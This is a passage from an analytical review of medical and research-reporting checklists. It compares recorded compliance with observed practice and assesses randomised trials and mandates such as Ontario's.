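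Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, describe an audit of this kind at a hospital in Split, Croatia, which reviewed 1,437 checklists from patients' files. On average, staff filled in 78.3% of the form at the start, 86.3% after a letter from the hospital's director, 92.0% after meetings with department heads and 94.7% after an internal audit. The section for staff names and signatures reached 100%. Each question offered "yes", "no" and "not applicable", so a form full of noes would apparently have counted as complete. The hospital had also told checklist coordinators that they were personally and legally accountable for the form's accuracy, which sounds like a large *f*. But the reviewers checked the forms for gaps and did not compare them with what happened in the operating room.

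Krstulović and colleagues describe the result as better adherence, but they measured completion. The teams may also have become more careful. We would expect higher completion both under Power's theory and if safety had really improved, so we can't use these figures to distinguish between the two.

Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, describe a more useful approach. Observers at their hospital in Adelaide found 3.5% compliance, in contrast with what staff had documented. After five rounds of changes, use of the checklist rose to 63%. That is much lower than the final figure in Split, but probably better news for patients, because the hospital began by observing what staff did.

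### How a list could change what people do

There are at least four ways a checklist could change conduct, and they don't all require the same kind of list.

The simplest way a checklist can change what people do is by reminding them. *Effects of the application of a checklist during trauma resuscitations*, a systematic review, describes two before-and-after studies of emergency teams treating injured patients. In one, the teams carried out 14 of 30 recommended tasks significantly more often after they got a checklist, and none less often. In the other, the teams carried out 18 of 19 tasks more often. Other changes at the same time may explain part of this, but a form filled in only as a formality probably wouldn't produce such a broad improvement.

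A checklist can also force people to pause and talk. Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, point out that if the benefit comes from talking, the items, and even the checklist itself, may hardly matter. An audit of ticked boxes could then penalise a team that had a good discussion but skipped some items. If the benefit comes from the items, a hospital should make sure that teams go through every one. A hospital needs to know where the benefit comes from before it can judge whether a team is using the checklist well.

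The pause may also give junior staff a chance to object. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, observers saw teams stop ten of these pre-surgery checks because of a safety concern, although most checks took less than a minute. However, someone might have spoken up in those ten cases even without a checklist.

Finally, a written claim can make its author accountable. An engineer who must sign a statement that a safeguard works may test it first. This could work even when one person fills in a long form alone, days in advance, whereas reminders and team discussions need the right people at the right moment. Catchpole and Russ doubt that signatures do much in hospitals and warn that they can encourage gaming. By the arithmetic above, the effect of a signature depends on whether anyone checks the claim.

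For surgical checklists, the ceremonial account and the more hopeful ones lead to different predictions.

| | If the list is a ceremony | If the list changes conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Staff fill it in when convenient, often after the step it covers | Staff go through it before the step, while they can still change course |
| Authority | Senior people skip it, and junior staff complete the record | Senior people take part, or stop when a junior colleague objects |
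| Length | Lists grow, because an extra tick costs little and shows concern | Short lists work better, because each item takes time and attention |

### Records against what observers saw

Researchers have also found a gap between records and videos outside Copenhagen. In *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) compared records with video of the time-out, the pause before the first cut, for 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian hospital. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the items, but the videos showed that they completed 46.8%. The patient's name was almost the only item without a significant gap.

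*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports similar results from direct observation of 294 operations in five British hospitals. The checklist was compulsory in the National Health Service at the time, and hospital audits showed high compliance. Teams attempted the time-out in 87% of operations but communicated all the required information in only 48% (141 of 294). They attempted the final pause in 9% (26 of 294).

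Another claim in circulation is that staff check 85% of items but do only 54% of the tasks. The figures appear to come from *Surgical Safety Checklist Compliance* (Sparks and colleagues, 2013), which compared completion with accuracy at a single hospital. A summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Study: 50% Accuracy in Surgical Safety Checklists*, puts completion at 85% and accuracy at about 50% across nearly 700 operations. Accuracy differs slightly from tasks done, since an entry can be wrong about a task that staff did carry out. In one year, participation in the checklist rose from 33% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed flat.

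Strict scoring explains part of these gaps. In Copenhagen, Møller and colleagues found that teams counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early, so this item passed in only 42% of the final pauses. Counting early is a weakness, because a sponge can go missing afterwards, but it is much better than not counting. Records can also understate what people do. Every Copenhagen team confirmed the patient's identity before the anaesthetic, but the nurses ticked that item in only 39 of 45 operations. In *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in a hospital in Santander*, observers saw anaesthetists carry out their checks and leave the boxes empty.

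The Copenhagen nurses recorded introductions at the time-out in 43 operations, but the videos showed them in 3. Strict counting can't explain this gap, because introductions have to be spoken aloud. Perhaps most of the staff already knew each other, which would be a good reason to skip the introductions but not to record them as done.

The nurses also probably ticked some items in a block instead of recording each check as it happened. Five items in the first part of the Copenhagen checklist cover matters as different as X-ray images and the risk of heavy bleeding, yet the nurses ticked all five in 31 operations and none in the other 14. The videos show that teams carried out these checks at very different rates. They discussed the risk that the patient would inhale stomach contents in 30 operations, but confirmed that the images were on display in only one.

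Large gaps are avoidable. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that observers at a hospital in Basel found 96% to 100% adherence to the time-out items. Adherence at the final pause was 22%, because key people were busy or had already left. Both parts of the checklist were carried out in the same hospital culture by much the same staff.

### Timing, authority and length

The evidence on when forms are filled in mostly supports the view that they are ceremonial. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* reports observations from a hospital where staff mostly did the pre-anaesthetic part of the WHO checklist after the time-out, when the patient was ready for the first cut. A nurse assistant usually handed the form to a nurse anaesthetist, who completed it without the rest of the team. By then, filling it in could not prompt anyone to check for a difficult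 airway before putting the patient to sleep.

Emergencies put more pressure on timing. Shrestha and Medhasi (2026), in *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, audited the files of 100 patients at a neurosurgical hospital in Nepal. The share of emergency patients with a form fell from 79% (15 of 19) in 2020 to 62% (10 of 16) in 2023, a difference that could easily be chance. In emergencies, staff had ticked the identity check in only 53% of cases and the marking of the surgical site in 20%. They filled in the final section, after the rush was over, about as well in emergencies as in other cases. The audit covered only forms, so it can't show whether staff skipped the early checks or just the paperwork, perhaps because they were racing to save lives.

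*Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* suggests a more practical explanation than ceremony for why the final pause is neglected. The end of an operation has no moment as hard to miss as the one before the first cut. The Basel results fit this explanation. If a list works by making people pause, it needs a point when everyone is present and the work can't continue without them.

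Authority matters, as both accounts would predict. Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and less likely to complete it thoroughly. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on these results, argue that surgeons set the tone for everyone else. The time-out is partly for the benefit of the nurses and the anaesthetist, so it is worth doing even though an experienced surgeon may no longer need the reminder. In the British study, the share of operations with an attempted time-out ranged from 42% to 100% between hospitals but did not differ significantly between surgical specialties, which suggests that local management matters more than the kind of surgery.

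The clearest case of a checklist without authority comes from Swedish orthopaedic surgery. For *The application of evidence-based measures to reduce surgical site infections*, researchers observed teams that accepted the time-out without complaint and used it in 45 of 69 operations. The checklist reminded staff to give antibiotics when nobody had done so. But antibiotics need time to take effect, and when the dose wasn't complete before the first cut, staff rarely told the surgeon. When they did, the surgeon generally went ahead. The checklist therefore seldom delayed the start of surgery. To do that, the team would have needed a rule that the operation waits for the full dose, and a nurse able to enforce it.

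The evidence on length is weaker. Catchpole and Russ compare hospital lists with the 13 checklists for an Airbus A319, which fit on one folded sheet. The Airbus lists average seven tasks, each at most three words long, and have no boxes to tick or lines to sign. The first WHO checklist has 21 tasks of up to 16 words, and a list from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tells users to "empower staff", which nobody can check off. Hospitals also add items. The Copenhagen version has 28, and the hospital in Split added a requirement to record six times, from the patient's arrival to their departure, to help analyse its operating room use. Recording these times may be useful to managers, but it doesn't make the operation safer.

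Half of the Copenhagen time-outs took 42 seconds or less, and teams covered about half of the eight items. The list may have been too long for the time people were willing to give it, or the teams may not have cared about a list of any length. More checking doesn't always wear people out. *No signs of check-list fatigue* reports that when three Swiss hospitals added a second briefing during surgery, the quality of the existing briefing before surgery improved. That was a before-and-after comparison, so the extra attention from researchers may have helped. A proper test would randomly assign similar teams to long or short versions of the same list.

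### Why high recorded compliance is weak evidence of use

"Compliance" often means very little. One gynaecology department defined it as having the form in the patient's file and achieved 93%, but only 22% of the forms had every item ticked. Turley and Brindle add that the person who reports compliance is often a member of the team and may be under pressure to report a good figure.

Even an accurate definition doesn't help if staff tick the box regardless. At the time-out in Copenhagen, the anaesthetist was supposed to mention any problems they expected. The following table is derived from the totals that Møller and colleagues report and how often the two sources agreed.

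| | Box ticked | Box blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed on the video | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not discussed on the video | 31 | 4 | 35 |
| Total | 40 | 5 | 45 |

The nurses ticked the box in 90% of the operations where the discussion took place and in 89% of those where it didn't. The discussion took place in 10 of all 45 operations (22.2%) and in 9 of the 40 with a tick (22.5%). A tick is therefore almost worthless as evidence of a discussion, although the recorded compliance rate for this item is 89%. These are small numbers from one operating room, and the records were more accurate for other items. For the patient's identity and the planned procedure, the records and the videos agreed every time, since every team confirmed both.

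High average compliance also makes it hard to tell good cases from bad ones. Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarises a study of 591 operations that compared those with delays, mostly caused by missing or faulty equipment, with those without. Adherence to the checklist was about 96% in both groups. A measure of whether the team had gone through the items purposefully was 77.1% for operations with delays and 80.5% for the rest. The difference is small and may not be causal, but it does not appear in the ordinary compliance figure.

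Raising recorded compliance to 100% makes this problem worse unless conduct improves too. If staff tick every box in every operation, careful and careless teams produce identical forms, and nobody can use them to find the operations where a check didn't happen.

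## Randomised trials of checklists in medicine and research reporting

If careful and careless teams can produce identical forms, researchers can't tell from the forms alone whether a checklist works. Randomised trials are the best way to find out. The study that made the surgical checklist famous was not randomised, and the randomised trials since then have had much less consistent results.

### The eight-hospital study

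Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications, including death, fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths alone fell by nearly half.

Care also changed. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as using a pulse oximeter and counting the sponges. Teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

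However, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% at one hospital where teams carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The fall may have come from the introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, or from something other than the checklist.

A before-and-after study can't separate these explanations, and in this one much changed besides the checklist. The researchers told each hospital's project leader where the hospital's care was weak, visited every site and helped train the staff. People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

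Haynes and colleagues replied to some of these objections. They pointed out that the study took less than a year, very little time for ordinary medical progress to cut complications by a third, and that a large group of American hospitals had no comparable fall in 2007. They also reported that complications fell whether or not a researcher was in the room. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because when no researcher was present, the surgical team filled in the study's data sheets itself and so still knew about the project.

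Later evidence from Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight, gives a concrete reason to worry about background trends. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of about 20,000 patients there. Patient outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital introduced the checklist. Deaths within 90 days fell from 4% to 3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

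The same review is more favourable overall. It covers 13 studies published up to 2022 and reports lower mortality in 12 of them. But this count gives a fall that may be due to chance as much weight as a large and certain one. The 13 include a study of Ontario, where a mandate brought no significant reduction in deaths. Most of them also compare patients before and after the checklist, as the original study did, so they share its weakness and could easily agree even if the result is wrong.

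Hospitals adopted the surgical safety checklist before anyone had established its effect. According to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), four countries already had nationwide programmes when the study's results came out, and Atul Gawande, its senior author, urged that there be "no time wasted" in introducing the list. The urgency was understandable because the checklist cost so little. But once a country requires the checklist everywhere, it has no hospitals left for a comparison group.

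### Norway's staggered introduction

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals that were not yet using the checklist in 2009. It was a stepped wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, but at a randomly assigned time. All five specialties worked as usual for three months, then adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in an order drawn by lot. For part of the trial, orthopaedic surgeons were using the checklist while urologists weren't, so a general improvement in surgery should have shown up in both specialties.

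Complications occurred in 19.9% of 2,212 operations before the checklist was introduced and 12.4% of all 3,083 operations afterwards. The figure usually quoted for afterwards is 11.5%, but it counts only the 2,263 operations in which teams used all three parts of the checklist. The 12.4% figure is fairer because the trial randomised when each specialty got the checklist, not whether teams used it fully. Teams may have skipped parts of it in the most rushed and dangerous cases.

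These figures also imply a complication rate for the 820 operations in which teams used only part of the checklist or none of it:

(0.124 × 3,083 − 0.115 × 2,263) / 820 ≈ 15%

That is worse than with full use, as supporters would expect, but clearly better than the 19.9% before the checklist, even though the teams didn't use the list at all in 207 of these operations. So something else probably differed between the two periods.

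The mix of patients changed. Orthopaedics, which adopted the checklist first, made up 33% of operations before the checklist was introduced and 55% of those in which it was fully used. Orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, other illnesses, urgency and time, and still found that the odds of a complication were 1.95 times as high without the checklist. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.59 to 2.40. This analysis again leaves out the 820 operations in which the checklist was not fully used. The paper therefore has one estimate that includes every operation and another that adjusts for the mix of patients, but no estimate that does both.

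The interval is probably also too narrow. Patients within a specialty share surgeons and routines, so 5,000 operations in five specialties provide less information than 5,000 independent ones, and the researchers did not calculate how much less. They also relied on complications that doctors recorded when patients went home. The doctors didn't know which results the researchers would examine, which reduces the risk of bias, but they may have recorded complications differently from one another.

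The evidence on deaths is weaker. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0% overall, which may be due to chance. Nearly all of the fall was at the smaller hospital, where the rate went from 1.9% to 0.2%, compared with 1.4% to 1.3% at the larger one.

Even with these problems, this is better evidence than the eight-hospital study that a surgical checklist can reduce complications. It doesn't show which part of the list does the work. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, looked into this at one of the two hospitals. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6% when teams used all three parts. Two kinds of care also improved:

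| | Before the checklist | With full use |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics before the first cut | 54.5% | 63.1% |
| Warm-air blanket | 35.3% | 42.4% |

The researchers linked both to fewer infections. Early antibiotics went with odds of infection 0.54 times as high, and warming with odds 0.24 times as high. It is tempting to conclude that the checklist prevented infections by prompting staff to do these two things, but the changes are too small. Suppose both links are fully causal, and treat odds as risks, which is close enough when infections are this rare. The extra antibiotics should then multiply the infection rate by

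(0.369 + 0.631 × 0.54) / (0.455 + 0.545 × 0.54) ≈ 0.95

and the extra warming should multiply it by

(0.576 + 0.424 × 0.24) / (0.647 + 0.353 × 0.24) ≈ 0.93

Together they would bring infections down from 7.4% to about 6.5%. The actual rate was 3.6%, so most of the fall must have had other causes, such as better teamwork, other care that nobody measured, or easier cases. Cavalcanti (2015), in *A cluster randomized trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention*, noticed that the benefits reported in earlier checklist studies also sometimes seemed larger than the changes in care could explain. This may be because checklists work through conversation, but it may equally be because the studies exaggerate the benefits.

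### Better care at birth, and the same amount of harm

The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, was much larger, and the researchers measured both care and harm (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017, *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*). They matched 120 public health facilities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the coaching and checklist programme. The checklist covers 28 practices, such as cleaning hands properly and giving oxytocin just after the birth to reduce bleeding. Over eight months, coaches made an average of 42 day-long visits to each facility in the programme to encourage staff to use the list and help them solve problems. The programme provided no drugs, equipment or clinical training.

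Independent nurses watched births at 15 of the 60 pairs of facilities. Two months into the programme, birth attendants with the checklist carried out 73% of the 18 practices on the observers' list, compared with 42% at the control facilities. At twelve months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. Attendants may have followed more of the practices because they were being watched, and those who had been coached knew better what good practice was. Still, a gap this wide is strong evidence that the programme changed what attendants did.

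The programme did not detectably change outcomes for mothers and babies. The researchers followed 157,145 mother–newborn pairs for a week after birth. They counted stillbirths, deaths of mothers or babies, and severe complications that mothers reported, such as seizures or heavy bleeding. At least one of these happened in 15.1% of pairs with the programme and 15.3% without it.

The risk with the programme was 0.99 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). Semrau and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 15% reduction, or a ratio of 0.85, which is just inside the interval, so the result doesn't prove that the programme had no effect. But the best estimate is almost exactly no effect, and deaths alone did not differ significantly either.

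Semrau and colleagues firmly reject one possible explanation for why better care didn't help, which is that the practices don't matter. Each practice had its own supporting evidence before it went on the list, and doctors have known since the 1840s that clean hands save mothers' lives.

The team returned to the question in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of 3,274 observed births. They pooled facilities with and without the programme and compared births by how many practices the attendants had carried out. No single practice was clearly linked to survival, but the total was. Each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a live-born baby would die within a week. The odds were 33% lower for each additional practice that involved caring for the mother or baby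 directly. Preparing supplies, such as a clean towel or blade, had no clear link to these deaths.

The trial's results are hard to reconcile with this apparent benefit of the checklist. At two months, the programme had raised the average from about 7.6 practices per birth to about 13.1. If each extra practice really cut the odds of death by 22%, the odds at facilities with the programme should have been about a quarter of those elsewhere (0.78 to the power of 5.6 is 0.25). Even the smaller gap at twelve months should have cut the odds by more than half. A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect that large.

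Most of the link between practices and survival is probably not causal. Part of it arises because a baby's survival affects which practices staff carry out. Newborns who had been weighed died at a third of the rate of those who hadn't, but only because staff don't usually weigh a baby who has just died. The same problem could affect breastfeeding and taking the baby's temperature. Semrau and colleagues also accept that a well-run facility may both carry out more practices and save more babies for other reasons, such as having staff who know when to send a woman to a larger hospital. A checklist can increase the number of practices staff carry out without making the facility well run.

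The programme did best at getting supplies ready at the bedside, but supplies help only if they are used. In the later analysis, a bag and mask for helping newborns to breathe was ready at 96% of births, but the observers didn't record how well anyone could use it. Hand hygiene reached only 35% even with coaching. Skin-to-skin contact, which keeps a newborn warm, started in 79% of births with the programme but lasted the full hour in just 19%.

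Perhaps harm falls only when staff do nearly everything right. Staff completed more than 85% of the practices in fewer than a fifth of the observed births, and death rates were lowest among those births. Semrau and colleagues point to programmes in Namibia and elsewhere in India that passed this level and reported substantially fewer deaths. A threshold would explain the trial's result, but well-run facilities would also be the most likely to pass it, and they could have fewer deaths for other reasons. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomise facilities to a programme that gets adherence above 85%.

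Attendants used the list at 57% of admissions at two months, but at only 17% by twelve months. Prompt use of oxytocin fell from 79.5% to 53.9% over the same period. Overall adherence to the practices on the list still stayed well above the level at the other facilities, so some of the habits seem to have persisted as use of the list declined.

### Brazilian intensive care

Researchers in Brazil got a similar result with much sicker patients. Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues (2015), in *A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention*, randomly assigned 118 intensive care units to a checklist programme or their usual routine. Each morning in the checklist units, a nurse read the items aloud during the team's round, and a doctor wrote down goals for the patient. In the afternoon, a nurse reviewed the goals and asked the doctor on call about anything still undone.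 The organisers also sent monthly reports on each unit's performance and text messages reminding staff about the rounds.

The organisers made a serious attempt to prevent box-ticking. They chose items by considering whether each step had good evidence behind it, whether staff often forgot it, and whether it led to a clear action. They rejected an item on nutrition because the evidence suggested it made no difference to patients, but most of the doctors and nurses at the planning meeting insisted on it, so the organisers restored it.

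The checklist programme improved four of the seven kinds of care measured. For example, staff used urinary catheters about 14% less and central lines (tubes placed in a large vein) about 10% less, both of which can cause infections. Staff also rated teamwork and the safety climate higher. In the checklist units, 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the others, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and each unit's death rate before the trial. The adjusted odds of death were 1.02 times as high with the checklist (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26).

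If surgical checklists save lives mainly by getting people to talk, an intensive care programme that improved teamwork might have been expected to save some too. But the measure of teamwork was a staff questionnaire, and people who have spent months on a teamwork programme may rate their teamwork more generously. The Hospitalist's *Daily round checklists ICU setting don't reduce mortality* gives simpler explanations for the result. The changes in care were limited, and the programme ran for only six months. All the units also either already held daily rounds with a doctor and a nurse or wanted to, so the checklist may have added less than it would have in a unit without those rounds.

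The Indian and Brazilian trials weaken a common argument for checklists, that outcomes must improve if the items are sound and people do more of them. Surgery might be an exception because an operation is short, the team is in one room, and a missed antibiotic or a lost sponge can do harm directly. Or the surgical studies might look better because they were smaller and had weaker controls. The evidence doesn't yet show which explanation is right, and finding out would take a surgical trial with many more than two hospitals.

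### Remembering a step and making a judgement

Checklists perform best in experiments where people know what to do but may forget it under pressure. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team had crisis checklists for some emergencies, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them. The trial couldn't measure survival because it involved no real patients, and teams in a simulation know that an emergency is coming. Still, the effect is large, because few people can recall every step of a rare procedure while a patient seems to be dying.

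Checklists have helped less with diagnosis, which usually can't be done by following steps. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) asked medical students in Japan to diagnose written cases, either by intuition or with one of two checklists. A list of possible diseases helped them with difficult cases, but a list of general advice on avoiding biased thinking didn't. Zwaan and Staal (2020) reviewed such experiments in *Evidence on Use of Clinical Reasoning Checklists for Diagnostic Error Reduction*. They found mixed results overall, though lists of specific medical content were more promising than lists about how to think.

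The list of diseases can remind the student of an illness they know about but haven't considered, whereas advice to avoid bias gives them nothing new to consider. Someone who has settled on the wrong diagnosis can read "have you considered alternatives?", sincerely answer yes, and carry on. An item that asks people to confirm that they have thought about something is therefore much weaker than one that names what they may have missed.

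BetterBirth included both an easier task, measuring a woman's blood pressure, and a harder one, acting on a dangerous reading. Very high blood pressure in pregnancy can lead to seizures, which magnesium sulfate helps to prevent. With the checklist, birth attendants measured blood pressure much more often but didn't give more magnesium sulfate. In the later analysis of 3,274 births, they measured the mother's blood pressure in 1,195 and gave the drug in seven. Most of the women measured wouldn't have needed it, but a measurement helps only if somebody recognises a dangerous reading, has the drug to hand and is confident enough to use it.

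### Asking scientists to fill in a form

Scientific publishing provides the most direct test of whether requiring a checklist improves what it documents. Many papers on animal experiments omit details that readers need to judge the work, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random. The ARRIVE guidelines list what such papers should report, and many journals endorse them.

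Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly split 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. The journal handled one group as usual. It required authors in the other group to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where their manuscript covered each item, before the paper could move forward. None of the authors, editors or peer reviewers knew about the trial. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then checked the 672 accepted papers against 38 items.

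Checklists were completed for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, but no paper in either group reported everything it should have. The median paper covered 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Only one of the 38 items, the description of the animals' living conditions, improved significantly, from 52% of papers to 74%.

It makes sense that this item improved, because authors who realise they left out the animals' diet or lighting can look it up and add a sentence. If they never calculated how many animals they needed, they can't fix that after the experiment, and admitting it would make the paper look worse. Keeping the people who assess the results from knowing which animals were treated is a basic protection against bias, and 19% of papers in both groups said whether the assessors knew.

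The trial may have missed a small general effect. Of the 38 items, 29 were reported at least slightly more often in the checklist group and six less often. For example, 7.5% of papers in the checklist group explained their sample size, compared with 3.5% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance because the researchers tested so many items. Hair and colleagues had planned to detect only larger changes because they thought a small one wouldn't justify the extra work for authors. The checklist also delayed papers, which took a median of 13 days to reach an academic editor, compared with 9 days without it.

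The main weakness of the procedure was that nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. A paper went ahead even if its authors gave a page number for something that wasn't there or ignored two requests for the form, so the journal didn't enforce what it told authors was a requirement. Hair and colleagues note that reporting improved at the *Nature* journals, compared with similar journals, after a different checklist became compulsory there at the revision stage. That study wasn't randomised, but it suggests that the result at *PLOS ONE* doesn't apply to every reporting checklist.

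*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which peer reviewers were emailed a list of ten important items that papers on clinical trials often leave out, and were asked to request anything missing. Published reports of trial results covered 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. Published plans for trials covered 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

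This was a short list of important items, sent to expert reviewers while authors could still change their papers, so length and timing can't easily explain the failure. The email was only a reminder, which reviewers were free to ignore, and the researchers didn't require editors to hold a paper back until the gaps were filled.

*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* improves reporting, according to another randomised trial (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had built the guideline items into the templates so that authors could use them from the first draft. So the problem with checklists may not simply be that they arrive after the paper is written.

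### Which links the trials tested

The trials tested different steps between completing a checklist and changing what happens in practice. Only the publishing trials recorded a decision by someone with the power to refuse, which was the journal's decision to accept or reject a paper. Journals accepted papers at about the same rate with and without the checklists.

| Trial | Completion | Adherence | Decision change | Outcome |
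|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian surgery (Haugen and colleagues) | All three parts used in 73% of operations | Modest gains at one hospital | Not tested | Fewer complications, effect on deaths unclear |
| Childbirth in India (Semrau and colleagues) | Used at 57% of admissions, later 17% | 73% against 42%, later 62% against 44% | No increase in magnesium sulfate | No detectable difference |
| Brazilian intensive care (Cavalcanti and colleagues) | Good, according to the researchers | Four of seven kinds of care improved | Not tested separately | No detectable difference in deaths |
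| Simulated crises (Arriaga and colleagues) | Not tested | 6% of steps missed against 23% | Not tested | No real patients |
| Diagnostic checklists (Shimizu and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Better diagnoses in hard cases with a list of diseases, not with general advice | No real patients |
| Animal research papers (Hair and colleagues) | 91% of accepted papers | One of 38 items improved | 51% of papers accepted against 55%, possibly chance | Not tested |
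| Reminders to reviewers of trial results (Speich and colleagues) | No form to complete | 69% of items against 67%, possibly chance | 48% of papers accepted in both groups | Not tested |

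## Natural experiments with mandatory checklists and scores

The medical trials had coaches, organisers or researchers who wanted the checklist to work. When a government introduces a checklist everywhere, it also reaches people who never asked for one, and they usually get less help. Researchers have studied such changes in operating rooms, restaurant kitchens and bail decisions.

### Ontario's surgical checklists

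In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began making hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals that introduced a checklist between June 2008 and September 2010. At each hospital they compared two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after. Surgeons performed 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second.

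| | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all operations | 0.71% | 0.65% | 8% |
| Deaths, patients admitted to hospital | 1.71% | 1.58% | 8% |
| Deaths, emergency operations | 4.51% | 4.12% | 9% |
| Complications, all operations | 3.86% | 3.82% | 1% |

All of these differences could be due to chance, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, health and type of operation. The odds of death were 0.91 times as high with the checklist (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). This rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study, but deaths could still have fallen by up to a fifth. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* therefore went further than the evidence when it reported that mortality "remained the same". If the fall in the table is real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

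The result for complications is more clearly disappointing. The odds of a complication were 0.97 times as high (0.90 to 1.03), so a reduction of much more than a tenth is unlikely. However, the data came from administrative records, which are less reliable than patients' charts.

Like the eight-hospital study, this was a before-and-after comparison. But surgery tends to get safer over time, so background trends are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

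Covering a whole province also protects against selective publication. Complications fell significantly at six of the hospitals and rose significantly at three. Any of the six could have published an impressive study of its own, but the other three probably would not have published their results.

### Was Ontario a fair test?

Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who led the eight-hospital study, defended the checklist in a published debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). They objected that the Ontario researchers had looked too soon and included too many low-risk operations, and that hospitals had got too little support.

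The objection about timing is fairly weak. Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods, and the eight-hospital study took less than a year.

The relative fall in deaths in Ontario was 8% with or without the lowest-risk patients. About 61% of patients went home the same day, and a fifth of all the operations were on eyes. Few such patients die whatever the surgical team does, so they have little influence on the relative fall.

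The objection about support is stronger. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. The reported figures also look too good. Hospitals put their compliance at 92% in the spring of 2010 and never below 98% afterwards. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that hospitals reporting 100% had achieved it. Each hospital's own checklist coordinator decided whether a checklist counted as complete, and the ministry published the totals. The Copenhagen videos give good reason to distrust figures produced this way.

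If Ontario's teams were skipping much of the list, the study is weak evidence of what a surgical checklist can do when teams use it properly. It is still good evidence about the mandate, because a mandate's effect depends on how teams respond to it. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada wrote in a reply published by Longwoods that they were "troubled by the methodology" and feared that the paper would do patients a disservice. That fear is reasonable if hospitals respond by dropping the checklist, but Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep it, mainly for its effects on teamwork.

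Scotland provides the best evidence that a mandate with more support can do better. Haynes and Gawande report that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that made the checklist a central part of surgical care. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement, so general improvements in hospital care probably don't explain the fall. New surgical techniques or safer anaesthetics might, since they would also have helped only surgical patients. The programme also included more than the checklist, so its other parts may have contributed.

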